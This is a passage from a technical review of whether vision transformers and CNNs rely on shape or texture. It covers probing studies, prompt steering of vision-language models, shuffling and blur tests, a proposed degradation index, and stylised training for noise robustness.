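A model could also solve a pair by using the seams rather than the whole layout, since each arrangement brings different edges together. Doshi and colleagues argue that seams aren't enough, because the BagNets, which process only small regions, solve at most four pairs. This rules out a simple strategy based on tiny details at the seams. It is less conclusive about the ViTs, which could recognise a larger fragment across two pieces, such as a complete ear, without using the whole layout.

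### Shape information under random textures

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether ViTs encode the extent of an object when its texture gives no clue. The study fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a frozen model's activity as input, to the patch tokens of each layer in 25 pretrained ViTs. The probe was trained on ordinary photographs to classify each patch as part of the main object (the figure) or the background (the ground).

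The researchers then kept the outline of each object but filled the object and the background with random textures or plain colours. If the probe had learned that fur is usually figure and grass is usually ground, it should fail on these images. They also tested it on random closed shapes surrounded by background, and on pictures divided by a curve, where people tend to see the bulging side as the object. The table shows the percentage of patches the probes classified correctly.

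| Model or rule | Photographs | Random textures | Surrounded shapes | Bulging regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-3-L | 98.1% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B | 96.6% | 96.0% | 95.0% | 67.5% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 96.2% | 93.3% | 91.8% | 64.2% |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 97.2% | 89.8% | 86.5% | 60.8% |
| Rule based on area | 92.4% | 94.4% | 66.0% | 54.8% |
| Position only | 79.8% | 79.8% | 72.1% | 53.1% |

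The probes for the strongest models perform just as well when the textures change. Probes for most models with supervised ImageNet training, including the ordinary ViT-B/16, perform worse after the change but still do much better than guessing from position. Similar probes on untrained ViTs did much worse, so the information comes from learning, not just from the architecture.

A ViT could do well on the random textures without encoding shape, by separating the two textures and then favouring the region of a typical size. A rule that knows the true borders and picks the object by its area gets 94.4% of the patches right, more than the probes of nine of the 25 ViTs. The surrounded shapes are better evidence of shape encoding because the area rule gets only 66% right there, and nearly all the ViTs do far better. The supervised ViT-B/16 is one of them, so it encodes something about closed shapes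 that neither texture nor area explains.

These results don't show that a ViT uses figure-ground information to choose a label. The researchers chose the probe's weights to extract figure and ground, while the model's classifier learned different weights for a different task. The information was also clearest in the middle layers, and later layers may discard some of it. Even a perfect map of the object wouldn't be enough to tell a cat from a fox. The paper acknowledges that its method can't show how figure-ground information affects other abilities. An experimenter could test whether the model uses this information for labeling by removing the probe's direction from the tokens and checking whether the labels change.

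ViTs encode texture well too. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) compared three transformers, CLIP, DINOv2 and iGPT, with an older CNN called VGG-19. The transformers had similar representations of textures ranging from simple black-and-white patterns to photographs of real surfaces. When 51 people were asked to pick the odd texture out of three, the transformers' representations predicted their choices better than VGG-19's did.

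CLIP and DINOv2 therefore separate figure from ground by shape and also encode textures in a fairly human-like way. They contain both kinds of information, so calling them shape-based or texture-based after reading only one of the two papers would be incomplete.

### Steering the preference with a prompt

If an encoder's output contains both shape and texture cues, the part of the system that reads that output can determine which cue is used. Gavrikov and colleagues tested this with vision language models, which combine an image encoder, usually a ViT, with a language model that answers questions about the image. They showed the models cue-conflict images and asked them to assign each to one of the 16 categories.

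When asked a neutral question, most of these models had a shape bias between 53% and 74%. This was often higher than that of CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder many of them use, which has a shape bias of about 60%. When asked for short descriptions of the images instead, the models averaged 64%, compared with 62% for the question, but they were less likely to mention either the shape or the texture.

They then reworded the prompt, for example by asking the model to identify the primary shape in the image. They also had another language model write new prompts and revise them based on the shape bias each produced. These changes moved the shape bias as low as 49% and as high as 72% with little change in accuracy. Steering towards texture often worked better than steering towards shape.

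Accuracy matters here because a model could reach a perfect shape bias by mislabelling every image whose texture it would otherwise have named. Accuracy held up, so the prompts seem to have switched the models from one correct cue to the other. The cue preference of such a system isn't a fixed property of its ViT. The tested models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may respond more or less strongly, but one clear case is enough to show that the same image information can support either answer.

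### Texture bias in circles and squares

Kayyam (2026) disputes the view that the old finding of texture bias was an artefact. In *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, an ICML position paper, he argues that feed-forward CNNs prefer texture because of their architecture, and that more data or augmentation won't change this. He agrees that textured backgrounds make the standard cue-conflict images hard to interpret. He also objects to tests that suppress one cue, because some of that cue remains. His solution is to use images so simple that he can control both cues completely.

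In Kayyam's main experiment, every square contains a striped grating and every circle contains dots, so a network can tell the two classes apart by shape alone or by texture alone. The images are 28 × 28 pixels, and the objects vary in size and position. He trained a CNN, a ViT and a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a network with neither convolutions nor attention) from scratch on 5,000 images, and repeated each experiment ten times. He also included a CNN with sparse activity.

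All the networks were nearly perfect when shape and texture agreed. When Kayyam put dots in the squares and stripes in the circles, their answers followed the texture. They also did better on images that contained only texture than on images that contained only shape. He reports this for the ViT as well as the CNNs and the MLP, and found the same with textured versions of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The sparse CNN relied more on shape in the first experiment but not in these later ones.

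The agreement between the two kinds of test shows that conflict tests and suppression tests needn't give opposite answers when the stimuli are clean. The complaint about backgrounds doesn't apply here either, since the textures in the conflict images stay inside the objects. But the results for the ViT and the MLP undermine the conclusion about architecture, because if networks without convolutions also follow the texture, convolution can't be the whole explanation. Kayyam himself notes that an MLP has no built-in preference for local patterns, so any reliance on texture must come from the data.

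The data seem to favour texture. A circle 12 pixels wide covers about 113 pixels and a square of the same width covers 144, so the shapes differ in only about 31 pixels near the corners, while the stripes and dots differ throughout the interior. Random sizes and positions make the corners even harder to use. A network of any architecture would learn the texture if it learns the easier cue first. The texture-only test also fills the entire image with the pattern, so its images contain more texture than the training images did.

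In the abstract of *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Kayyam's stronger argument is that apparent shape bias usually reflects local fragments, not the structure of the whole object. The finding that hybrid images track edge drawings more than silhouettes supports this, as does the ResNet-50's low score on anagrams.

His case is weaker for ViTs. He calls them only a partial solution because they are still insensitive to patch shuffling that makes an image meaningless to people. That may describe some supervised ViTs, but DINOv2 and SigLIP solved 44 and 56 of 72 anagrams, which a model that ignored the arrangement of patches couldn't do. A small ViT trained on 5,000 tiny images of circles and squares is also weak evidence about models that learned from millions of photographs. Repeating the experiment with fainter textures and more distinctive shapes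 would show whether the networks inherently prefer texture or use whichever cue is easier to learn.

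## Tests that weaken shape or texture

Suppression tests weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph and leave the others as intact as possible. The model never has to choose between conflicting cues, so the tests measure how much it relies on each feature instead of which cue it prefers. Burgert and colleagues used such tests to argue that CNNs depend mainly on local shape and that modern training or newer architectures can reduce this dependence. In July 2026, Jiang and colleagues objected that operations on shape and texture may remove different amounts of useful information. When they tried to equalise those amounts, they reached the opposite conclusion about CNNs.

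### Shuffling, smoothing and removing colour

Burgert and colleagues tested 20 people and 12 image models on 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 everyday categories. They shuffled a 3 by 3 grid of squares to weaken global shape and a 6 by 6 grid to weaken local shape. Converting the photographs to greyscale removed colour. For texture they used a *bilateral filter*, which replaces each pixel $p$ with a weighted average of its neighbours $q$:

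$$\hat x_p=\frac{\sum_q w_{pq}\,x_q}{\sum_q w_{pq}},\qquad w_{pq}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert p-q\rVert^2}{2\sigma_s^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta_{pq}^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)$$

The first factor decreases as the distance between the two pixels grows, as in Gaussian blur. The second decreases as their difference in colour, $\Delta_{pq}$, grows, so pixels across a strong edge have little influence and the edge stays sharp.

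In Burgert and colleagues' example images, the neighbourhood is 12 pixels wide, $\sigma_s$ is 75 and $\sigma_c$ is 170. At these settings, distance hardly matters within the neighbourhood. If the program adds up the colour differences over the three channels, as the widely used OpenCV library does, the second factor takes these values:

| Two neighbouring pixels | Difference per channel (out of 255) | Weight |
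|---|---|---|
| Lit and shaded sides of a hair | 10 | 0.98 |
| Two sides of the faint edge in the earlier noise example | 25.5 | 0.90 |
| Ginger ear and pale wall | 100 | 0.21 |
| Black and white zebra stripes | 200 | 0.002 |

The filter therefore separates strong contrasts from weak ones, which only roughly matches the division between shape and texture. It smooths a faint outline almost as much as fur, and it preserves a zebra's stripes.

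Each participant saw a photograph for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of noise to limit after-images, and then chose one of the 16 categories or "not clear". Nobody saw the same photograph twice, so a participant couldn't recognise a shuffled cat from having seen the original.

### Four measurements of the altered images

Burgert and colleagues checked their operations with four measurements that compare an altered image with its original. Two concern texture:

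- *Local variance* is the variance of brightness within small squares, averaged over the image.
- *High-frequency energy* is the share of the image's energy above a cut-off frequency, which they set at 11.

The other two concern shape:

- *Edge structural similarity* compares maps of edge strength.
- *Gradient correlation* is the correlation between the pixel-to-pixel changes in brightness in the two images, averaged over the horizontal and vertical directions.

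Of the five smoothing filters compared, the bilateral filter offered the best compromise between removing high frequencies and keeping edges. Gaussian blur removed more texture and still preserved shape reasonably well, while median and box filters damaged edges much more.

These measurements are useful for comparing smoothing filters, but they are less informative about shuffling. The texture measurements take the form

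$$\min\left(1,\frac{\phi(\hat x)}{\phi(x)}\right)$$

where $\phi$ is the local variance or the high-frequency share. If the seams of a shuffled image raised its local variance by 30%, the score would still be 1. False detail therefore doesn't register at all.

The shape measurements also depend on position. Moving the whole cat 20 pixels to the left would sharply lower the gradient correlation because its edges would no longer line up with the original ones, even though its shape would be the same. A low score can therefore mean that an operation destroyed a contour or only moved it.

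### Retained accuracy in people and models

Local shape was the most damaging feature to lose for people and for every model in this selection from Burgert and colleagues' results:

| | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
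| ConvNeXtV2 (a recent CNN) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT-B | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| Swin-B | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The paper's appendix describes some of the same figures as plain accuracies. This is very unlikely to be correct, because it would mean that people scored 99.9% on greyscale photographs but only 96.9% on the originals.

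The CLIP ViT comes closest to people on global shape, local shape and texture. Part of the gap between people and the other models comes from the scoring. Burgert and colleagues added up a model's probabilities for all the ImageNet classes in a category and accepted the answer only if the total exceeded 50%. A model that gave "cat" 45% and every other category less would be marked wrong, while an equally unsure person could click "cat" and be marked right.

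The paper also rescored three CNNs by accepting whichever category ranked first. ConvNeXtV2's score under the 6 by 6 shuffle rose from 64.7% to 74.8%, close to the human score of 76.3%. The modern ResNet-50 rose only from 61.8% to 66.5%, so its gap to ConvNeXtV2 grew from 3 points to 8. The pattern across features stayed the same, as the paper says, but differences of a few points between models clearly depend on the scoring method. The paper doesn't report the alternative scores for the ViTs.

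The results for texture also depend on how fine the categories are. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 retained an average of 62% of its accuracy after texture suppression, compared with 79.5% on the 800 photographs. A model may recognise a smoothed cat as a cat but not as a tabby. The 800 photographs were also unusually easy, so the categories may not explain the whole difference. Local shape still mattered more than texture, both on average, with 24% of accuracy retained after it was suppressed, and in 88% of the classes. The exceptions included zebra, corn and stone wall, which have strong repeating patterns and depended unusually little on local shape.

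A model that has lost one cue can use another, so Burgert and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 on images with two features weakened at a time. The model was pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on several collections of everyday photographs. It did best when only shape remained and worse when only texture remained, and it lost almost all of its accuracy when only colour remained. This makes it less likely that texture looked unimportant only because colour could replace it.

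### Training and attention

Burgert and colleagues conclude that modern training or newer architectures can greatly reduce a model's reliance on local shape, but they don't say which matters more. They also question the idea that transformers are inherently more shape-oriented than CNNs. The clearest evidence for the effect of training comes from the two ResNet-50s, which share an architecture with 25.6 million parameters. The standard one trained for 100 passes through ImageNet with only random crops and horizontal flips. The modern one trained for 600 passes and added image blending, pasted or blanked rectangles, and other random alterations. Under the 6 by 6 shuffle, the modern one's retained accuracy was 34 points higher.

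The ViT-B/16 retained less than 2 points more than the modern ResNet-50, which is within the uncertainty from testing on 800 photographs. ConvNeXtV2, a CNN with a third of the ViT's parameters, retained slightly more than the ViT. The CLIP ViT has the same patch size and number of parameters as the supervised ViT but retained 12 points more, which again suggests that the difference comes from training.

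This is good evidence that training has a large effect and that a ViT doesn't necessarily depend less on local shape than a CNN. It is weaker evidence that attention has no effect, because the ViT-B/16 that Burgert and colleagues compared with the modern ResNet-50 has the lowest local-shape score of the four transformers. DeiT-B and Swin-B retained 73.0% and 71.3% without any pre-training beyond ImageNet, while no CNN in the study exceeded 64.7%. But those two transformers also have about three times as many parameters as ConvNeXtV2, and their training recipes differ in several details, so the advantage could come from size, training or attention.

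Modern training also didn't help every architecture equally. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, two CNNs with fairly elaborate training recipes, retained only 24.0% and 21.7% under the 6 by 6 shuffle, less than the standard ResNet-50. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that architecture or capacity may explain this, and that nobody has systematically separated the contributions.

### Seams and patch contents

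Shuffling a photograph also draws a grid of straight seams across it. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues took the narrow borders of the squares from a shuffled image and pasted them onto the original. The result has a visible grid but an intact cat. They tested three CNNs:

| Model | 4 by 4, lines only | 4 by 4, shuffled | 8 by 8, lines only | 8 by 8, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
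| ResNet-50, standard | 80.9% | 54.8% | 54.0% | 6.9% |
| ResNet-50, modern | 87.0% | 83.7% | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95.7% | 85.9% | 91.1% | 34.7% |

Shuffling always did more damage than the lines alone, and Burgert and colleagues infer that seams can't explain the whole effect. They are right about that, but the seams' share of it varies enormously. With the 8 by 8 grid, the modern ResNet-50 and ConvNeXtV2 have nearly identical shuffled scores. Lines alone cost the ResNet-50 about 45 points, which is two-thirds of its loss under shuffling, and cost ConvNeXtV2 only 9. Someone who read just the shuffled scores would conclude that the two networks rely equally on local shape. (The pasted lines also interrupt real contours, so some of the damage they do is to shape.)

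The comparison suggests that the modern recipe's benefit doesn't come simply from teaching the network to ignore seams, which the recipe could do by blanking and pasting rectangles. The lines of the 8 by 8 grid hurt the two ResNet-50s about equally, but the one trained with the modern recipe did far better once the squares were moved.

The control includes no ViTs and doesn't cover the 6 by 6 grid used in the main results. On a 224-pixel image, that grid's squares are about 37 pixels wide, so they don't line up with a ViT's 16-pixel patches, and roughly half of the patches contain a seam.

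An experimenter can avoid this by shuffling squares made of whole patches, as Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did in *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*. The shuffle leaves the contents of every patch unchanged, and they point out that for a ViT it is equivalent to shuffling the position vectors. Their ViTs often still labelled the images correctly, sometimes with high confidence, even when the arrangement looked meaningless.

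A ViT-B/16 trained only on shuffled photographs reached 79.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, about 5 points less than a normally trained ViT, but it lost 17 points on a collection of artworks and other renditions. Local content is therefore enough for most of a ViT's accuracy on ordinary photographs. The result doesn't show that texture alone is enough, because a square made of several patches can hold a complete ear. The retrained model may also use cues that the normal one ignores.

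Researchers disagree on whether tolerance of shuffling is good. In 2021, Naseer and colleagues listed it among the strengths of ViTs. Qin and colleagues regard it as a weakness because they think it shows ViTs use features that mean nothing to people. Burgert and colleagues treat the CLIP ViT's tolerance as a sign that it resembles people, who recognised 6 by 6 shuffles quite well when choosing from 16 categories.

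By the definition of feature reliance, a model that retains high accuracy after shuffling depends less on the shapes that the shuffle damaged. A model that recognised a tabby entirely by its fur would do very well on this test. The ViTs' advantage over the standard ResNet-50 is therefore not evidence that they rely more on shape. The ViTs also retained more accuracy after texture suppression, so they probably have more ways of recognising an object when any one cue is weak.

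### When one operation does more damage

Suppose a model retains 92% of its accuracy after texture suppression and 64% after shuffling. The model may rely more on local shape, or shuffling may have removed more of the information needed to tell a cat from a dog. That loss of information would affect any observer, and people did lose far more accuracy from shuffling (24%) than from the bilateral filter used to suppress texture (2%).

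One crude adjustment is to divide each model's retained accuracy by the human figure for the same operation:

| Model | Local shape, relative to people | Texture, relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 36% | 81% |
| ResNet-50, modern | 81% | 89% |
| ViT-B/16 | 83% | 94% |
| DeiT-B | 96% | 95% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 99% | 97% |

The gap between the two columns remains large for the standard ResNet-50 but disappears for DeiT-B and the CLIP ViT. We can't tell from this how much information each operation removed, because people may also rely heavily on local shape. In the raw scores, every model seems to need local shape most, but comparing the scores with a common reference can lead to a different conclusion.

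### The Semantic Degradation Index

Jiang and colleagues propose a reference that doesn't depend on people or on the networks under test. They describe each photograph with handcrafted wavelet features, which measure light and dark patterns of different sizes and directions. They use the clean photographs to build a space that separates the categories well, then place the altered photographs in the same space and measure how well the categories are still separated.

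If $J_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is the separability of the categories in clean photographs and $J_{\mathrm{cond}}$ is their separability after an operation, the Semantic Degradation Index is

$$\mathrm{SDI}=1-\frac{J_{\mathrm{cond}}}{J_{\mathrm{clean}}}$$

The fraction is the share of separability that remains after the operation, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share lost. An SDI of 0 means no separability was lost, and an SDI of 1 means the categories are indistinguishable in this space.

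With just two categories and one feature, a standard measure of separability, which goes back to Ronald Fisher in 1936, divides the squared distance between the category averages by the sum of the variances within the categories:

$$J=\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{s_1^2+s_2^2}$$

Suppose clean cats average 2 on the feature and clean clocks average 6, each with a variance of 1. Then $J_{\mathrm{clean}}=16/2=8$. If blur moves the averages to 3 and 5 without changing the variances, $J_{\mathrm{cond}}=4/2=2$ and the SDI is $1-2/8=0.75$. If another distortion doubles both variances without changing the averages, $J_{\mathrm{cond}}=16/4=4$ and the SDI is 0.5. The blur did more damage here, so comparing retained accuracy directly would be biased against texture.

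The remedy is to apply each operation at many strengths and compare the results at equal SDI. These invented figures show how the conclusion can change:

| Operation | SDI | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mild blur | 0.25 | 80% |
| Strong blur | 0.75 | 20% |
| Strong distortion | 0.75 | 30% |

At an SDI of 0.75, the model does worse under blur than under distortion, which suggests that it relies more on texture. Comparing mild blur with strong distortion would instead make the model seem to rely on shape.

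### The reversed result for CNNs

Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with Gaussian blur and shape with *grid distortion*, which lays a grid over the photograph, moves the grid's points and warps the picture to match. An ear may be stretched or bent, but it stays attached to the head, and the warping adds no seams.

They used the same four measurements as Burgert and colleagues to check a representative setting of each operation, with a blur of 2 pixels and a grid of 8 steps. A score of 1 means no change:

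| Measurement | After Gaussian blur | After grid distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Local variance | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| High-frequency energy | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| Edge similarity | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Gradient correlation | 0.57 | 0.015 |

Each operation mainly affects the feature it targets, though blur also damages edges considerably. The gradient correlation of 0.015 overstates the loss of shape because, as noted earlier, warping moves edges even when they remain recognisable.

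Jiang and colleagues then compared blur with distortion at equal SDI for five CNNs (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and MobileNetV4). All five retained less accuracy under blur throughout the range the two operations shared. They conclude that these CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, at least under these operations, and contrast this with the earlier conclusion, which came from operations that were not matched for damage.

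But matching the damage may not be what reversed the conclusion. At the representative settings, with no matching at all, four of the five CNNs already retained less accuracy under blur. EfficientNet was the only exception, with 75.5% under blur and 72.7% under distortion. For ResNet-50, the two studies' unmatched results compare as follows:

| Study | Texture weakened | Shape weakened |
|---|---|---|
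| Burgert and colleagues, standard ResNet-50 | 79.5% (bilateral filter) | 27.6% (6 by 6 shuffle) |
| Jiang and colleagues | 64.1% (Gaussian blur) | 72.3% (grid distortion) |

The conclusion for this architecture reverses when the operations change. The shape score rises by 45 points, while the texture score falls by 15. The studies may have used different trained copies of the network, but a difference this large suggests that cutting a photograph into squares and bending it are very different tests of "shape". Testing whether unequal damage explains Burgert and colleagues' result would require calculating the SDI for the bilateral filter and the shuffle at several strengths.

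### Five ViTs under blur and distortion

Jiang and colleagues tested five transformers at the same representative settings:

| Model | Blur | Distortion | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-ImageNet | 73.1% | 78.4% | 90.3% |
| Swin-B | 79.5% | 84.2% | 96.9% |
| CLIP ViT | 85.2% | 85.9% | 95.1% |
| BEiTv2 | 86.6% | 87.2% | 98.8% |
| DeiT3 | 93.5% | 85.3% | 99.1% |
| Average of the five transformers | 83.6% | 84.2% | 96.1% |
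| Average of the five CNNs | 68.3% | 72.3% | 91.5% |

The transformers retained 15 points more than the CNNs under blur and 12 points more under distortion. Both families classified the same altered photographs, so the comparison needs no matching. The transformers kept their advantage at most other strengths of blur. The two families did about equally well under mild distortion, but the CNNs fell behind when it was severe.

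Individual ViTs differed in whether they did better under blur or distortion, so their almost equal averages on the two tests don't show that they rely equally on texture and shape. DeiT3 retained 8 points more under blur than under distortion, while ViT-ImageNet retained 5 points less. Without DeiT3, the other four would average 81.1% under blur and 83.9% under distortion. Under blur, the transformers also differed by up to 20 points, more than the gap between the two families, and EfficientNet beat ViT-ImageNet.

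DeiT3's training probably explains its result. *DeiT III* (Touvron, Cord and Jégou, 2022) describes a recipe that applies one of three alterations, chosen at random, to each training image: greyscale, Gaussian blur or solarisation, which inverts bright colours. About a third of the training images are therefore blurred and another third are grey. DeiT3 has the highest retained accuracy of the ten models on blur and greyscale, but the third highest on distortion, which isn't part of the recipe.

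DeiT3's training recipe includes blurred images, so its 93.5% could mean that it needs fine texture less, that it has learned to recognise blurred texture, or both. Blur also helped on unaltered images. In one comparison by Touvron and colleagues, adding blur to a recipe that already included greyscale raised a ViT-B's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs from 81.0% to 82.7%.

Jiang and colleagues also tested how well the models' internal features predict activity in the human visual cortex, using brain scans from eight people. The predictions got worse when the features came from blurred or distorted photographs, but less so for the transformers. This suggests that the transformers' features change less when an image is damaged, which is consistent with their retaining more accuracy. The test doesn't show which features transformers share with people, because outlines, textures and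 much else could help predict brain activity.

Jiang and colleagues draw no conclusion about shape versus texture in ViTs at equal SDI. They compare blur with distortion on a common scale only for the CNNs. For the transformers, they plot each operation separately to compare the two families. The table above can't settle the question either, because it compares one arbitrary strength of blur with one arbitrary strength of distortion. The matched result for CNNs shouldn't be extended to ViTs, especially since two of the five ViTs differ clearly in direction.

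### How far the index can be trusted

The SDI measures category information in wavelet features, but a ViT may use quite different information. If the wavelet features separate categories mainly by coarse patterns, which survive blur, a strong blur would have a low SDI even if it erased fine details that the network needs. Tests at equal SDI would then compare severe blur with mild distortion, and the network would seem to rely on texture. If the SDI instead underestimated the damage from distortion, the evidence for texture reliance would be stronger than it looks. Repeating the calculation with other kinds of features would show how much the result depends on the choice of wavelets.

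Jiang and colleagues also constructed the space from the same 800 clean photographs on which they measured $J_{\mathrm{clean}}$. With an average of 50 photographs per category, some of the separation may come from chance differences between these particular images. Suppose $J_{\mathrm{clean}}$ is 8 on those photographs but would be 5 on new ones from the same categories. An operation that disrupted only the chance differences could lower $J$ from 8 to 5, giving an SDI of $1-5/8\approx 0.38$ even though it removed no real category information. The altered images come from the same photographs, so they keep some of these chance differences, and blur may preserve more of them than distortion does. Measuring separability on photographs not used to construct the space would remove this bias.

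Even a perfect measure of lost information wouldn't measure how unfamiliar an image is to a model. In the earlier example, suppose an operation adds 10 to the feature in every photograph, so that cats average 12 and clocks average 16. The variances and the distance between the averages don't change, so the SDI is 0. But a classifier that had learned to call anything above 4 a clock would now label every cat a clock. So even when blurring and bending have equal SDI, a CNN may do worse under blur because blurred images are less familiar to it than bent ones. DeiT3's results suggest that familiarity matters a good deal.

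Jiang and colleagues recognise some of these limits, saying that the index doesn't make two operations identical or isolate shape from texture perfectly, and that their conclusions depend on the chosen features, operations, models and photographs. Using the index is still better than ignoring the problem, because a fair comparison between operations needs some common scale.

### Changing a cue without damaging the image

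The visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues largely avoid the matching problem, because each picture in a pair shows a complete animal and neither is a damaged version of the other. The large gap they found between a supervised ViT and SigLIP also suggests that training matters, and doesn't depend on any scale of damage. But the anagrams don't measure how much a model relies on fur when it is available.

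To weaken texture, an experimenter can replace the surface pattern instead of smoothing it. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* replaces it with random fillings, using six versions of each photograph. As a control, the fillings of object and background are swapped so that neither pattern always marks the object. Unlike blur or the bilateral filter, this method keeps the outline exactly where it was, even where it is faint. The study tested only encoding, but the same images could test reliance if researchers recorded the labels that the ViTs assign to them. The random textures would still add misleading evidence, so a plain grey filling would be a useful comparison.

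## Whether reliance on shape protects against noise

Geirhos and colleagues argued that noise, rain and snow easily distort an object's texture, while its shape stays relatively stable. This suggests that a model that recognises objects by their contours should stay accurate under noise. The idea still motivates new training methods for CNNs, such as the one in *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025).

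Each step needs its own evidence. To show that noise hides texture, experimenters have to measure how much category information the textures in real photographs lose when noise is added. The earlier single-patch calculations showed that noise hides low-contrast patterns, which are often textures but can also be faint outlines. To show that contours survive, experimenters have to show that the model, not just a person, can detect them among the false edges that noise adds. To show that using contours keeps a model accurate, they have to change how much the model uses them, keep the rest of its training the same, and measure its accuracy under noise. Nearly all the research concerns this last step, and the most careful experiments use CNNs.

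### Training on stylised images

Geirhos and colleagues tested the idea on a ResNet-50, a CNN. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. The outlines mostly remain, but the surface patterns no longer predict the class. They confirmed this with BagNet-9, the CNN which uses only regions of 9 × 9 pixels. Its top five guesses included the correct label for 70.0% of ordinary photographs, but for only 10.0% of stylised ones after training on stylised images.

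Training on the stylised images raised the ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The table shows its accuracy on clean photographs and its error on ImageNet-C relative to AlexNet, where lower is better:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Zoom blur | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 79.8 | 74.7 | 79.9 | 76.7 |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 71.2 | 88.8 | 90.9 | 77.3 |
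| Both | 74.6% | 66.2 | 69.6 | 80.5 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ordinary again | 76.7% | 75.9 | 71.7 | 79.7 | 73.8 |

The result for noise supports the hypothesis. The network trained only on stylised images made fewer errors under noise than the ordinary network, even though it was 16 points less accurate on clean photographs.

The same network did much worse under defocus and zoom blur, although both leave large outlines visible. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the paintings contain too much fine detail and that the network came to depend on sharp edges. If so, an outline helps only when the corruption leaves it in the form the network learned.

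Besides making texture useless, stylising shows the network a much greater variety of colours and brushstrokes, which could teach it to tolerate irrelevant patterns of any kind, including noise. In that case, the rise in shape bias might have nothing to do with the gain under noise.

### Separating stylisation from shape bias

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these explanations in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, again with CNNs. They trained ResNet-18s on 20 ImageNet classes. Some of the networks learned from edge maps, black-and-white line drawings that an edge detector makes from the photographs. Edge maps keep contours and discard texture without adding variety of style.

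Most of the networks trained first on their special images, then on a mixture of those and ordinary photographs. All of them labelled about 87% of clean photographs correctly, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain the results. Mummadi and colleagues counted how often each network named the shape or the texture in 100 cue-conflict images. The shape-bias column below comes from those counts, and the last column shows average accuracy over all fifteen corruptions.

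| Special training images | Named shape | Named texture | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

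The network trained on edge maps named the shape four times as often as the ordinary network, but it was slightly less accurate on corrupted images. Adding styles to the edge maps raised that accuracy by almost 10 points. The blended images, which contain natural textures as well as styles, gave the highest accuracy, although the network trained on them named the shape fairly rarely. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes a network robust and that shape bias is mostly a by-product. Their results with a ResNet-50 were similar, with accuracy on corrupted images of 52.2% for edge maps, 58.0% for ordinary training and 78.2% for stylised photographs.

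The results also depend on how shape bias is measured. Mummadi and colleagues count shape answers, and by that count the edge-map network is more shape-biased than the one trained on stylised photographs. By the usual ratio it is less shape-biased (75% against 94%), because it also named the texture more often. Across the six networks, accuracy on corrupted images has a correlation of about −0.04 with the number of shape answers but about 0.4 with the ratio. Six networks are too few for either correlation to be reliable. Still, the hypothesis looks somewhat less implausible by the ratio, and a network that ignores texture may be a better test of it than one that often names shapes. The main conclusion holds, since the network with the highest accuracy has the second-lowest shape bias by either measure.

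The edge-map network reached 67.8% under speckle noise, which is stronger in bright areas, while the ordinary network reached 61.3%. This result favours the hypothesis, but the average over fifteen corruptions also hides it. The edge-map network did worse than the ordinary one on frost and pixelation. So training on edges may have helped with noise in particular, though by less than a simple version of the hypothesis would predict. Of the two networks, only the edge-map network was trained with style randomisation, which randomly rescales internal features, so some of the gain could come from that.

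Edge maps are an imperfect way to teach a network to find contours in noisy images, because their lines are clean. A network can learn to recognize a cat in a clean drawing and still fail to find the cat's outline among the thousands of false edges that noise creates.

Ordinary networks already seem to extract much of what they need to classify corrupted images. In their last experiment, Mummadi and colleagues kept all the filters of the ordinary ResNet-18 fixed and used corrupted images to retrain only the numbers that scale and shift its features. Its accuracy rose from 61.3% to 82.7% under speckle noise and from 43.0% to 77.3% under Gaussian blur. The edge-map network also improved after the same retraining, but only to 80.2% and 71.7%. Much of the ordinary network's failure under noise therefore came from how it weighted its features, and could be corrected without learning more about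 shape.

### Shape bias as a predictor

If shape bias protected networks in general, more shape-biased networks should be more robust. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. Its robustness score averages accuracy on ImageNet-C, on a separate set of ten corruptions, and on a collection of naturally difficult photographs.

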